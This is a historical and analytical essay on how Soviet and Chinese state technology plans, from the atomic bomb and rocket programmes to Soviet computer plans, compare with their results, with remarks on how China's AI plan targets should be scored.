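# Soviet and Chinese Technology Plans, Their Results, and What China's AI Plans Signal

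## What a state technology plan contains and how to score it

A state technology plan is an official document that names the technologies a government expects to see, wants or intends to fund over a fixed period, usually three to twenty years. The Soviet Union ran its economy on five-year plans from 1928, and China has issued its own since 1953. Both states added longer or narrower plans for science, weapons and single industries, and China has had a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Foreign governments, companies and forecasters read these documents for clues about what the two states will be able to build, and when. Most plans contain several kinds of statement, and some kinds are more useful as clues than others.

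### Forecast, target and signal

A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, so events can prove it right or wrong. A target is a result that planners order or hope for, and they often set it above what they expect so that people will strain to reach it. A signal is whatever an outsider can infer from a plan about future capability, spending or priorities. If a government orders ten research reactors and builds four, it has missed its target badly, but outsiders could still learn from the plan where its money was going.

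Planners have a reason for mixing these. Dzherman Gvishiani explained it in *Methodological Problems of a Comprehensive Programme of Scientific and Technological Progress* (1983), a paper for a United Nations meeting in Moscow. He was deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology, one of the bodies behind the Comprehensive Programme, the Soviet forecast of science and technology for the next two decades. He wrote that the programme made recommendations to planners and then forecast the country's development, "should the recommendations be adhered to". He distinguished this from an ordinary forecast of events outside anyone's control.

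It is reasonable to make such a forecast conditional on the state following its recommendations. If a state owns the steel, the money and the laboratories, the number of computers it can expect to have in ten years depends on how many it decides to build. But the condition also makes the forecast hard to refute, because when the computers fail to appear, the forecaster can answer that nobody followed the recommendations. To score such a forecast, an outsider has to check whether the recommendations entered the plans, whether the ministries carried them out, and whether the promised result followed. Gvishiani's own review of earlier programmes covered only the first of these. He reported that nearly every top-priority change and two-thirds of the proposed measures had entered the plans, which does not show that the forecasts were right.

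Chinese officials are more open about using plans to signal. China adopted a law on national development plans on 12 March 2026, and Wei (2026) compares its successive drafts in *Law on National Development Plans*. Under Article 4, a five-year plan states the state's strategic intent, sets the priorities of government work and guides the behaviour of "social actors", a phrase that replaced the narrower "business entities" of the earlier drafts. Under Article 27, central government money goes first to the major tasks and projects in the plan. A technology's inclusion in the plan is therefore some evidence about spending, even if the plan gives no number for it. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, calls the current plan a "communication tool" that the party leadership uses to coordinate the actions of a very large country.

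The drafters also mark how seriously officials should take each target. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation of the plan for 2026–2030, lists twenty main indicators, eight "binding" and twelve "anticipatory" (other translators write "indicative"). The government assigns responsibility for binding indicators to particular regions and departments, and chinapolicy's *5 year planning less mechanism more* cites the Party journal Qiushi on the strict accountability that follows. For anticipatory indicators, the government undertakes to create favourable conditions. The indicators for schooling, air quality and grain capacity are binding. All three innovation indicators, which are of most interest to a technology forecaster, are anticipatory. They still influence officials because, as Hofman notes, the main indicators help to shape performance reviews.

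### Who writes the plans

Three bodies did most of the Soviet Union's technology planning. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the economic plans that ministries and factories had to fulfil. The State Committee for Science and Technology, established in that form in 1965, prepared technical forecasts and drafted the list of major research problems for the next five-year plan. The Academy of Sciences, an elected body of leading scientists with its own research institutes, dominated basic research and helped with planning. The Communist Party's leadership set the priorities for all three. According to Cocks's *Science Policy in the Soviet Union*, a 1980 study for the US National Science Foundation, the long-term plans were largely forecasts that nobody had to follow, while the five-year and annual plans contained binding orders.

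Cocks also warned against imagining a tidy chain of command. The industrial ministries' own institutes received about 80 percent of the official science budget, and the academies received about 8 percent. The ministries could often ignore the bodies that were supposed to coordinate them. The state committee in charge of inventions recommended ninety inventions and innovations for the 1975 plan, and the ministries adopted 9 or 10 percent of them.

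In China, the Communist Party's Central Committee first issues recommendations for a plan. The State Council, the cabinet, then organises the drafting, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves the result. China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) describes the new law as formalising this order. The main drafter is the National Development and Reform Commission, the closest body China now has to Gosplan. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a consultancy newsletter, reports that the commission consulted ministries, local governments, and state-owned and private companies on the current plan.

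Narrower plans sit below these. The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, and Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, explained its importance in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). Five months later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan that turned part of the State Council's broad language into numerical targets for 2020. The ministry's plan is usually a better source of checkable numbers than the State Council's.

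Under Articles 28 to 32 of the 2026 law, the department that drafts China's five-year plan also does the detailed work of monitoring it and writing the mid-term and final evaluations. This matters for scoring because the legislature and the auditors, which have powers of oversight, start from the drafters' account. The annual plans work similarly. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) covers both the results of the 2025 plan and the draft plan for 2026.

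The effect is visible in the current five-year plan, which opens with the statement that China had accomplished the principal objectives of the previous plan "with success". One target for 2021–2025 was an 18 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* concludes from its own calculations that China missed it. The government's table, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reproduces in part, gives a cut of 17.7 percent. The miss is small on the official figure, and the word "principal" leaves room for it, but the opening statement does not mention it.

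### Five kinds of target

Some targets are for spending, such as the target in China's 2026–2030 plan for research and development spending "across society" to grow by more than 7 percent a year in constant prices. This includes company spending, so the state only partly controls whether the target is met. Spending figures also depend on what statisticians count. Official Soviet science spending was 4.8 percent of national income in 1975, but Cocks estimated about 7 or 8 percent throughout the 1970s by including development work inside factories, which the official figures left out.

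Other targets set the quantity to be produced, measured in tonnes, units or money. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council's AI plan, the "core" AI industry is to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries are to exceed 10 trillion. Because the 2030 target for related industries is ten times the core target, whoever sorts companies into the two groups has a large influence on whether China meets the targets.

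A localisation rate is the share of a product or component that domestic firms supply. Made in China 2025, the State Council's 2015 industrial plan, is the best-known source of localisation targets. The rate's definition leaves unclear whether to count goods from a foreign company's factory in China, or a Chinese machine with an imported controller.

Forecasters care most about targets for technical capability, and the two Chinese AI documents of 2017 express these very differently. The State Council wanted China's AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. Scoring that requires choosing whom to compare and on what, and the standard moves every time a foreign laboratory improves. The industry ministry's plan, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), sets targets of 96 percent average accuracy in Chinese speech recognition and 128 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for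 data-centre chips. The chip target is close to a proper test, but the speech result still depends on which recordings the testers choose.

A precise target can also be unclear. The same ministry wanted the best Chinese diagnostic system to detect more than 95 percent of common diseases in medical images, with a false negative rate under 1 percent. But a false negative rate under 1 percent already means detecting more than 99 percent of cases, so the 95 percent is either redundant or a measure of something else, perhaps the range of diseases the system can handle.

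Planners also set targets for laws and institutions. The 2017 AI plan called for initial AI laws, ethical norms and a capacity for "security assessment and control" by 2025. Outsiders can check whether a law exists, but "initial" is vague enough that a very limited law could count, and a law may go unenforced. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a target that uses it may concern accidents, malfunctioning systems, foreign threats or political stability.

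### Scoring a plan against its result

Five questions are enough to compare a plan with what happened. Did the country meet the target? If not, how far short did it fall? How does the result compare with the trend baseline, meaning the result expected if earlier growth had continued without the plan? Was the measure well defined? What did the planners leave out?

People who write about plans tend to stop after the first two, but the baseline often changes what a target implies. Chinese research spending grew by 9.1 percent in 2025. If that year was typical, China could meet its new target of more than 7 percent even if spending grew more slowly than before. A forecaster might conclude that Beijing expects a slowdown, but officials may have chosen a floor they were sure to clear, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

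Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to know what the plan could have included. The industry ministry listed convolutional, recurrent and long short-term memory networks as examples of mainstream algorithms that its neural network chips should support. It did not list the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers had published about six months earlier.

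Suppose domestic firms supply 20 percent of the industrial valves that a country's factories buy, and planners order a rise to 70 percent within ten years. On the earlier trend, the share would have reached 30 percent by then, but it reaches 45 percent.

| Invented example | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Planned gain (20 to 70) | 50 |
| Actual gain (20 to 45) | 25 |
| Shortfall against the target (70 − 45) | 25 |
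| Gain to expect on trend (20 to 30) | 10 |
| Lead over the trend baseline (45 − 30) | 15 |

So the country missed the target by 25 points and made half the planned gain, but it beat the trend by 15 points. Critics and supporters could each cite an accurate result, though both could still be misleading. If the 45 percent includes valves from foreign-owned local factories, it may be a poor measure of domestic skill. If the planners set no standard for quality, factories may have bought more domestic valves but worse ones.

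The baseline is the least certain number in the table because nobody can observe it. Suppose the domestic share rose from 15 to 20 percent in the five years before the plan. If it kept gaining 5 points every five years, it would reach 30 percent after a decade. If it kept growing by a third every five years, it would reach about 36 percent, which cuts the lead over the trend from 15 points to about 9. Both methods are reasonable, and an analyst who reports only one hides how much the result depends on that choice.

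Even a solid lead over the trend would not prove that the plan caused the gain. Planners often back industries that are already taking off, and then the acceleration would have come anyway. For example, according to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), China's technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. An unrelated event may also have caused the gain. In the valve example, a foreign supplier might have gone bankrupt during the decade, or a trade dispute might have made imports expensive, and buyers would have turned to domestic firms even without the plan.

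An analyst can reduce the doubt by checking whether growth quickened before or after the plan's publication, following the plan's money to particular factories, or comparing valves with similar goods that the planners ignored. The comparison is the most useful check but also the easiest to get wrong, because planners presumably had reasons for picking valves. An analyst can also give the plan too little credit. If the share had ended at exactly 30 percent, the plan would have looked useless, even though the earlier growth might have stalled without it.

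## Weapons and space programmes in the Soviet Union and China

The trend baseline is easier to guess for atomic bombs than for industrial valves. It is zero, because no Soviet or Chinese ministry would have built a bomb without an order from the leadership. In both countries, central direction has its best record in weapons and rockets, but published plans revealed least about these programmes.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

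The Soviet Union had a small uranium project from September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon led it. The historian David Holloway guesses in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that it employed a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In May 1945, Kurchatov was still asking for only about 400 more.

Stalin expanded the Soviet atomic project on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the wartime cabinet he chaired, which put all uranium work under a nine-man Special Committee. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, chaired the committee and also took charge of spying on foreign bomb work. A new First Main Directorate managed the laboratories, mines and factories. Gosplan had to set up its own unit for the project, led by a deputy chairman who gave up his other Gosplan work.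 The budget listed the funding as "Special Expenditures", and outside organisations needed special permission to ask about the directorate's work.

Ministries normally haggled with Gosplan over steel and labour. For the atomic project, the Special Committee decided what the directorate needed and Gosplan entered it in the plan. Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov and Stalin* (1946) record that Stalin told him that January to work "on a Russian scale" and not look for cheap ways of doing things.

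In August 1945 Soviet planners did not know where they would get the uranium for their atomic project. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it, about half of them finding or mining uranium. According to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of uranium metal for his first two reactors, but the Central Asian mines produced only enough ore in 1947 for about 25 tonnes. Most of the uranium in the first industrial reactor in 1948 came from stocks that Soviet troops had seized in Germany and from German and Czech mines. Prisoners did much of the labour, and at the end of 1947 the camp at the plutonium works in the Urals held 20,376 of them. Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a Russian account of the project, that the hurry also damaged the environment and the workers' health.

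Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described in detail. According to the archivist William Burr (2009), espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, but more slowly.

The atomic bomb, the most famous success of Soviet technology planning, was about two years late. Kurchatov first promised it for 1947, but Beria had to tell Stalin that they could not meet the date, and the test did not take place until 29 August 1949.

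American officials were astonished at how early the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, on 29 August 1949. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), analysts in October 1946 expected a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, and they repeated this estimate five days before the test. The later estimate was more specific than the 1946 forecast but less accurate, because its most probable date was almost four years too late. Kurchatov's original schedule had put the bomb too early, though by a smaller margin.

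The analysts went wrong mainly over uranium. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little, over reports from an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. The informant reported that the works was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough calcium for perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the analysts thought Soviet reserves could support. They also based their timetable on the American project, without allowing for the help Moscow got from spies and from knowing that a bomb would work.

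The Supreme Soviet of the U.S.S.R.'s published *Law on the Five-Year Plan* (1946) covered the years to 1950, but it would not have shown readers when the bomb was due, because that schedule was in other papers. That June, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) set out the weapons laboratory's work in a top-secret resolution that called the bombs "jet engines S".

The project's existence, however, was hardly a secret. In 1946 the *New Five-Year Plan* article in New Zealand's Evening Star reported that Beria was directing atomic research. In 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, boasted that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Time's *Atomic Age to Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that American scientists had been saying much the same for two years, and that Russia might still lack the many industrial techniques involved. After the test, Soviet officials did not admit to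 it and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947, the deadline Kurchatov had missed.

### China's twelve-year science plan

Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in early 1955, a year before they began serious work on the science plan often credited for it. Wang (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, describes how they made that plan. In January 1956, Premier Zhou Enlai called for the fields China needed most urgently to approach the world's best by the end of 1967. About 1,000 scientists suggested problems to work on, and some 600 specialists then spent four or five months living in a Beijing hotel, turning the suggestions into a plan.

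The planners had to decide whether to organise the plan by scientific discipline or by what the state needed. Officials and Soviet advisers favoured state needs, under the slogan "let tasks lead disciplines", and the first version had 55 tasks. Scientists worried that any subject without a practical use would be neglected. Zhou sympathised, and the planners added a 56th task for basic theory and later a 57th for scientific information.

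The planners made some of the choices on engineering grounds. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who had recently returned from the United States, argued that China should put missiles ahead of aircraft. A missile flies only once, so its materials do not have to last, and he thought China could build one sooner. The planners agreed, and then picked six items for immediate action: the bomb, missiles, radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers. The last four also had civilian uses, but the weapons designers needed all of them. The government founded new institutes for these four fields the same year.

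The government circulated the plan widely among officials but told the public only its goal and deadline. A July 1956 poster, *Knowledge is power*, carries the slogan about reaching the world's advanced level within twelve years. It shows a book titled "Peaceful use of atomic energy" with an olive branch sticking out, and Task 36 of the plan had almost the same name.

An outsider who saw the full list could have inferred that China was probably building nuclear missiles, because rockets, atomic energy, electronics and computers were at the top, whatever the tasks were called. The Soviet government did see it. In 1957 about 700 Soviet specialists reviewed the plan and wrote some 1,200 pages of comments, and Beijing used the plan as a blueprint in negotiating for Soviet aid.

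That aid ended by the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers. By then Mao had punished hundreds of thousands of intellectuals, some by sending them to labour camps, and his Great Leap Forward, a campaign of mass mobilisation, had ended in famine. Officials nevertheless concluded in 1963 that 50 of the 57 tasks had met their goals for 1962. But they also recognised that those goals amounted to the state of the art in the 1940s, so China was still about twenty years behind.

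American analysts were meanwhile trying to predict when China would first test a nuclear weapon. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) had already concluded from aerial photographs that China had started a more ambitious programme than analysts had thought. In August 1964 new photographs convinced them that a site at Lop Nor, in the western desert, would be ready for a test in about two months. But the only production reactor they had found seemed to have started too recently to supply material for a bomb. They noted that it made little sense to finish a test site with nothing to test. Even so, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year, though it could not rule out an earlier one.

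China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days later. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts believed was unfinished. Their photographs of the test site were a better guide than their theory about the fuel. As in 1949, they had counted the supplies they could find and given too little weight to what they might have missed.

In October 1966 a Chinese missile carried a live nuclear warhead to its target. On 17 June 1967 China tested a hydrogen bomb, two years and eight months after its first atomic test. The United States took more than seven years to make the same step. China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970. The Chinese call these achievements "Two Bombs, One Satellite", using a word for "bomb" that also covers missiles.

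The 1956 plan deserves more credit for China's bomb than for its satellite. The leadership had already chosen to build the bomb, so the plan contributed the surrounding science and a basis for requesting Soviet help. The planners drafted their list of new technologies before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the list did not include a satellite. Mao called for one in 1958, but after a long interruption, serious work resumed only in 1965. Someone who had read the secret plan in 1957 could have predicted a Chinese nuclear missile fairly well but would have had less reason to predict the satellite.

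### Why the bombs worked and the Moon rocket did not

These programmes had several advantages that plans for consumer goods or factory automation lack. The first was that another country had already shown the technology could work. After Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership knew that an atomic bomb was possible and could fund every route to one at once. Targets in a catch-up plan are also more believable, because the planners know the result has been achieved before.

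The bomb also had only one customer, the country's leaders, who paid for it and cared very little about its price. No Soviet ministry could ignore a committee under Beria, whereas Cocks found that in 1975 ministries could ignore most of the inventions a state committee recommended to them.

China set equally clear priorities in late 1956, when Zhou passed on Mao's view that the country should slow its general arms build-up but develop the bomb, missiles and a few related items. Wang argues that this commitment was the part of the 1956 consensus that survived the political turmoil of the next decade. A poor country can fund a few programmes generously by underfunding others, which is one reason not to treat a bomb as evidence of general technical strength.

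Finally, a nuclear test is very hard to fake. A factory manager can count tractors that do not run as output, but everyone present can see whether a bomb explodes. Beria distrusted his own scientists so much that after the 1949 test he drove over to ask a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same. Foreigners could check as well. On 3 September an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and on 23 September President Truman announced the Soviet explosion.

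This account draws only on successful programmes, though, and a failed one might have had the same advantages. The N1, the giant rocket that was supposed to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon, had some of them. The state was the only customer, the project cost 4.5 billion roubles, and a launch is about as hard to fake as a bomb. Yet all four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed, the second when the rocket fell back onto its pad. The Communist Party's Central Committee then cancelled the project, according to David's *Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed*.

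Soviet designers were trying to land the first person on the Moon, against a rival with a head start in money and political backing. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*, Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet spacecraft, personally presented his landing plans to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1963, but Khrushchev's interest then cooled. A firm commitment came only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy's.

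The other difference is that nobody made the designers work together. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how Korolev fell out with Valentin Glushko, the chief designer of Soviet rocket engines, over which propellants to use. They almost came to blows and eventually stopped communicating, and Korolev went ahead without him. People involved in the project later blamed its failure on this quarrel. Siddiqi also mentions shortages, technical limits and managerial gridlock, and one failed rocket is not enough evidence to tell which mattered most. But the quarrel is hard to reconcile with the view that central direction explains the bombs, because a central authority is supposed to settle disputes between chief designers.

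The Soviet public knew none of this, and neither did most foreigners. After the American landing in July 1969, Soviet officials denied that they had ever been competing, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Soviet Race to the Moon*. The denial was convincing enough that Walter Cronkite, America's best-known newsreader, said in 1974 that the Russians had never been in the race. Censors repeatedly blocked an article on the subject by Sergei Leskov, a science journalist at the government newspaper Izvestiia, and it appeared in August 1989 only after a senior minister personally approved it. A few Western experts had interpreted the evidence correctly all along, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*.

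This kind of secrecy distorts a forecast differently from the secrecy around the bomb. The Soviet Union publicised Sputnik and the first human spaceflight but hid the N1 Moon rocket. A Soviet success rate in space calculated from public announcements would have been much too high, while Cronkite, relying on the same announcements, underestimated what the Soviet Union had attempted. China now announces many of its space goals in advance, including some in Made in China 2025, so outsiders can at least notice when it misses one.

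### The biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, on 10 April 1972. The treaty came into force in March 1975. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee had secretly approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress.

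The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by a new organisation called Biopreparat, which was civilian in name. A foreigner who saw one of Biopreparat's institutes named in an official document could reasonably have taken it for a medical or industrial institute.

The convention gave other governments little means of checking compliance. Britain's original draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. American agencies also misled Moscow. From November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, until mid-1971, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing it. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation did not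 affect the Soviet decision.

Foreign governments had suspicions but could not prove them. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the US government asked about the deaths the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

Britain obtained proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme in late October 1989, when the director of one of the programme's main research institutes defected there. The British and American governments protested privately in the spring of 1990, and their leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close the programme up to fifteen times between that May and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew. When Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who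 later emigrated, brought the draft reply to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister Victor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a 2013 presentation from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

Military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, so even its members did not always know the truth. The programme is therefore an extreme case of a problem outsiders have with any closed state, where even the leaders' sincere statements may be wrong.

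In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military laboratories to visits, but the talks on how to arrange them had collapsed by 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Russian government says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work.

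The case shows that a signature was weak evidence of compliance when nobody could inspect and it took a defector to expose the cheating, fourteen years after the treaty came into force. It does not show that Moscow cheated on every treaty. China's present pledges on AI raise the same question of who can check them.

### Reading around the secrecy

Soviet officials removed whatever they wanted to hide from a plan before publishing it, so an omission proved very little. A programme missing from the plan might not have existed, or it might have employed 600,000 people. Secrecy also covered ordinary economic data. A decree reprinted in the *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* (1947) made some information about trade a state secret unless officials had already published it.

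Scientific journals sometimes revealed more than plans did. In the early 1950s two researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, established from old Soviet periodicals that the Soviet Union had begun atomic work at about the same time as the United States, as Time reported in *Science Russian Manhattan Project*. This was much easier to do after the Soviet atomic test, when they knew what to look for, than it would have been beforehand.

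In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had used the same method on the Americans. He noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the physicists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He guessed correctly because physicists in both countries normally published, so their silence was unusual. In March 1948 the CIA's field staff reported that the flow of useful science from the Soviet Union had stopped completely. By then Soviet officials were hiding so much that the Americans could not tell from the silence whether a bomb was five years away or, as it turned out, seventeen months.

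## Soviet computer plans, 1966–1990

A country can become a nuclear power with a few working bombs, but to gain much from computers it needs factories that make thousands of reliable machines and thousands of offices that know how to use them. Soviet leaders paid little attention to either until the early 1960s, because they thought of computers mainly as tools for scientists. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 in the United States.

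The Soviet machines were also hard to use. Workers assembled them largely by hand, in batches of about twenty, and two computers of the same model could differ so much in their circuits that a program written for one would not run on the other. The factories offered little help after delivery, so customers did their own repairs, which created further differences.

### The decision to copy IBM

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a single family of computers modelled on IBM's System/360, released in 1964. The IBM models ranged from small to very large, but all could run the same programs, given enough memory and speed. The Soviet version, called the Unified System or Ryad ("series"), was to be a third-generation design, meaning that it would use integrated circuits, chips that each hold several transistors. Soviet industry was not yet mass-producing these chips.

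The government never announced the decision, but A. A. Dorodnitsyn of the Academy of Sciences told American businessmen about it in late 1967. A year later Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland reluctantly agreed to help build the machines.

According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the planners expected a proven design to spare them years of development. They also wanted IBM's program library, the largest in the world, and hoped to supplement their own output by importing IBM-compatible equipment.

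Some Soviets strongly opposed copying American computers because they found it degrading, but they also had better arguments. In 1971 the CIA thought Soviet equipment was at least a generation behind, but it judged the logical design "rather good" and located the worst problems in mass production and user support, which copying an American design would not fix. Even a Ryad that was ready by 1975 would only match a machine that Americans had mastered in 1964. The argument for copying was that domestic designers had produced more than thirty models since 1955, most of which could not share programs and had too little memory for office work.

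Copying saved less time than the planners had hoped. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reports that the Soviets took longer to copy System/360 than IBM had taken to develop it. Soviet engineers reproduced the general organisation of the IBM machines but designed the hardware around their own components. Their operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, was therefore not an exact copy, and most IBM programs needed changes before they would run.

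East German engineers copied more literally. They dismantled IBM equipment, measured the parts and needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. Their computer, the ES-1040, was reliable and could apparently run unmodified IBM programs, but it contained American, West German and Japanese components.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) concluded that Soviet-bloc users had most of the system software IBM had released before 1978. It also found that the first Ryads and the second generation, copied from IBM's next series, had each reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM originals. By that measure, copying kept Soviet mainframes a steady distance behind IBM's.

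### The Ryad shortfall of 1971–75

The published five-year plan for 1971–75 said only that the country would begin series production of new computer systems based on integrated circuits. The Soviet Union met that target, because its factories were making the smaller Ryads in series by 1975. But officials had encouraged people to expect far more. In 1971 Rakovsky, a deputy chairman of Gosplan, spoke of 12,000 to 15,000 third-generation computers over the five years. The CIA inferred from this and similar remarks that Moscow hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975.

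The best-known verdict comes from the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), which concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies had produced only 10 to 15 percent of the Ryads they anticipated. That percentage compares the CIA's estimate of production with figures that Rakovsky had only hinted at. The CIA estimated that the six countries had made about 1,700 machines, which is 14 percent of Rakovsky's lower figure and 11 percent of his higher one. About 1,370 of the machines were Soviet, so Soviet output alone would be 9 to 11 percent.

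The comparison may also be slightly unfair. In the CIA's 1973 account, Rakovsky was talking about third-generation computers in general, and the 1,700 exclude another family of these that the Soviet Union was developing to control industrial processes. Including them would raise the percentage by an unknown amount, but the Ryad programme was in trouble either way. Series production started in late 1972 instead of 1970, and the two largest models were still under development in 1975.

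The computer industry as a whole roughly kept to its growth trend, while Ryad, its most publicised product, fell far behind. According to official figures, the value of the industry's output grew from 905 million roubles in 1971 to 2,927 million in 1975, or about 34 percent a year, close to the 32 percent it had averaged since 1960. Ryads accounted for 10 percent of the five-year total and 17 percent of output in 1975.

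The official total is an imprecise measure of computer production, however, because it includes spare parts and perhaps calculators. In 1971 the CIA valued all the digital computers made in 1970 at only about 150 million roubles. If the official category included as much besides computers as the CIA's figure implies, Ryad's share of actual computer production was probably well above 10 percent.

The Ryads that did reach customers were weaker than their designers had intended. The CIA compared the original goals for four models with typical machines in use:

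| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Actual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 (Hungary) | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The main cause of both shortfalls was a lack of good chips. Until 1973 Soviet factories made few of the right kind, many were defective, and the military took the best. Workers wired circuit boards by hand because the industry lacked automatic machines. Disk drives were so scarce and held so little that the computers could not store many of IBM's programs.

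### The national computer network

Soviet planners wanted these computers partly to run the economy. In the late 1950s Aksel Berg and other enthusiasts for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and societies, began arguing that computers could do the country's economic planning. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, became the main advocate of a national planning network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. It was meant to link factories, ministries and planning bodies and give planners current figures on the whole economy.

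The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, traces the plans for a state network of computer centres, which the Party and government ordered in 1963. Specialists studied the network from 1964 to 1966, but the necessary hardware did not exist. Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic data, both wanted to control the network, and other users thought each had too narrow a view of their needs. A Party congress approved the larger OGAS scheme in 1971. Later calculations showed that the network would need 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres attached to particular industries and 22,000 others, but the country had only about 7,000 computers in 1970.

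Even after the Party approved the system, the people who would have to supply its data had little reason to want it. Factory directors routinely asked for more materials than they needed and hid how much they could produce, and accurate shared records would have made both harder. Honest directors had little to gain either. The ministry overseeing a radio factory in Barnaul kept cutting the factory's supply requests even when accurate computer reports backed them. A television factory in Lvov installed a system designed to schedule supplies to the minute, but planners scheduled deliveries only to within three or four months.

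By 1987 only 8.4 percent of industrial enterprises had a computerised management system, though these were mainly large enterprises, so their share of output was higher than 8.4 percent. Most used the system for bookkeeping, and few had a direct connection to a ministry or regional network. Poor equipment and telephone lines would have delayed OGAS even if everyone had wanted it, but the contractor thought the managers' incentives mattered more.

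### A million personal computers by 1990

In January 1985 the Politburo approved a programme to spread computers through the economy by 2000, and a decree soon afterwards extended it to schools. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) reports that the leadership wanted as many as 10 million personal computers in schools over the next decade or so. Andrei Yershov, an Academy of Sciences computer specialist who worked on the programme, said the first stage alone needed 1 million. Schools were due to receive about 1,300 Soviet-made computers that year. All secondary schools had to teach a computing course, so those without computers were to teach a version that did not need any.

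The five-year plan for 1986–90 called for 1.1 million computers, about 400,000 of them for pupils in the ninth and tenth grades, according to a report in the trade publication Tech Monitor on a conference talk by Richard Staar of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Even if the factories had met the target, schools would have received less than half of what Yershov said they needed.

They did not come close by the end of 1989. A chapter of official Soviet statistics, *Научно-технический прогресс* ("Scientific and technical progress"), gives the output of personal computers:

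| Year | Personal computers made |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 8,800 |
| 1986 | 27,600 |
| 1987 | 51,600 |
| 1988 | 120,000 |
| 1989 | 229,000 |

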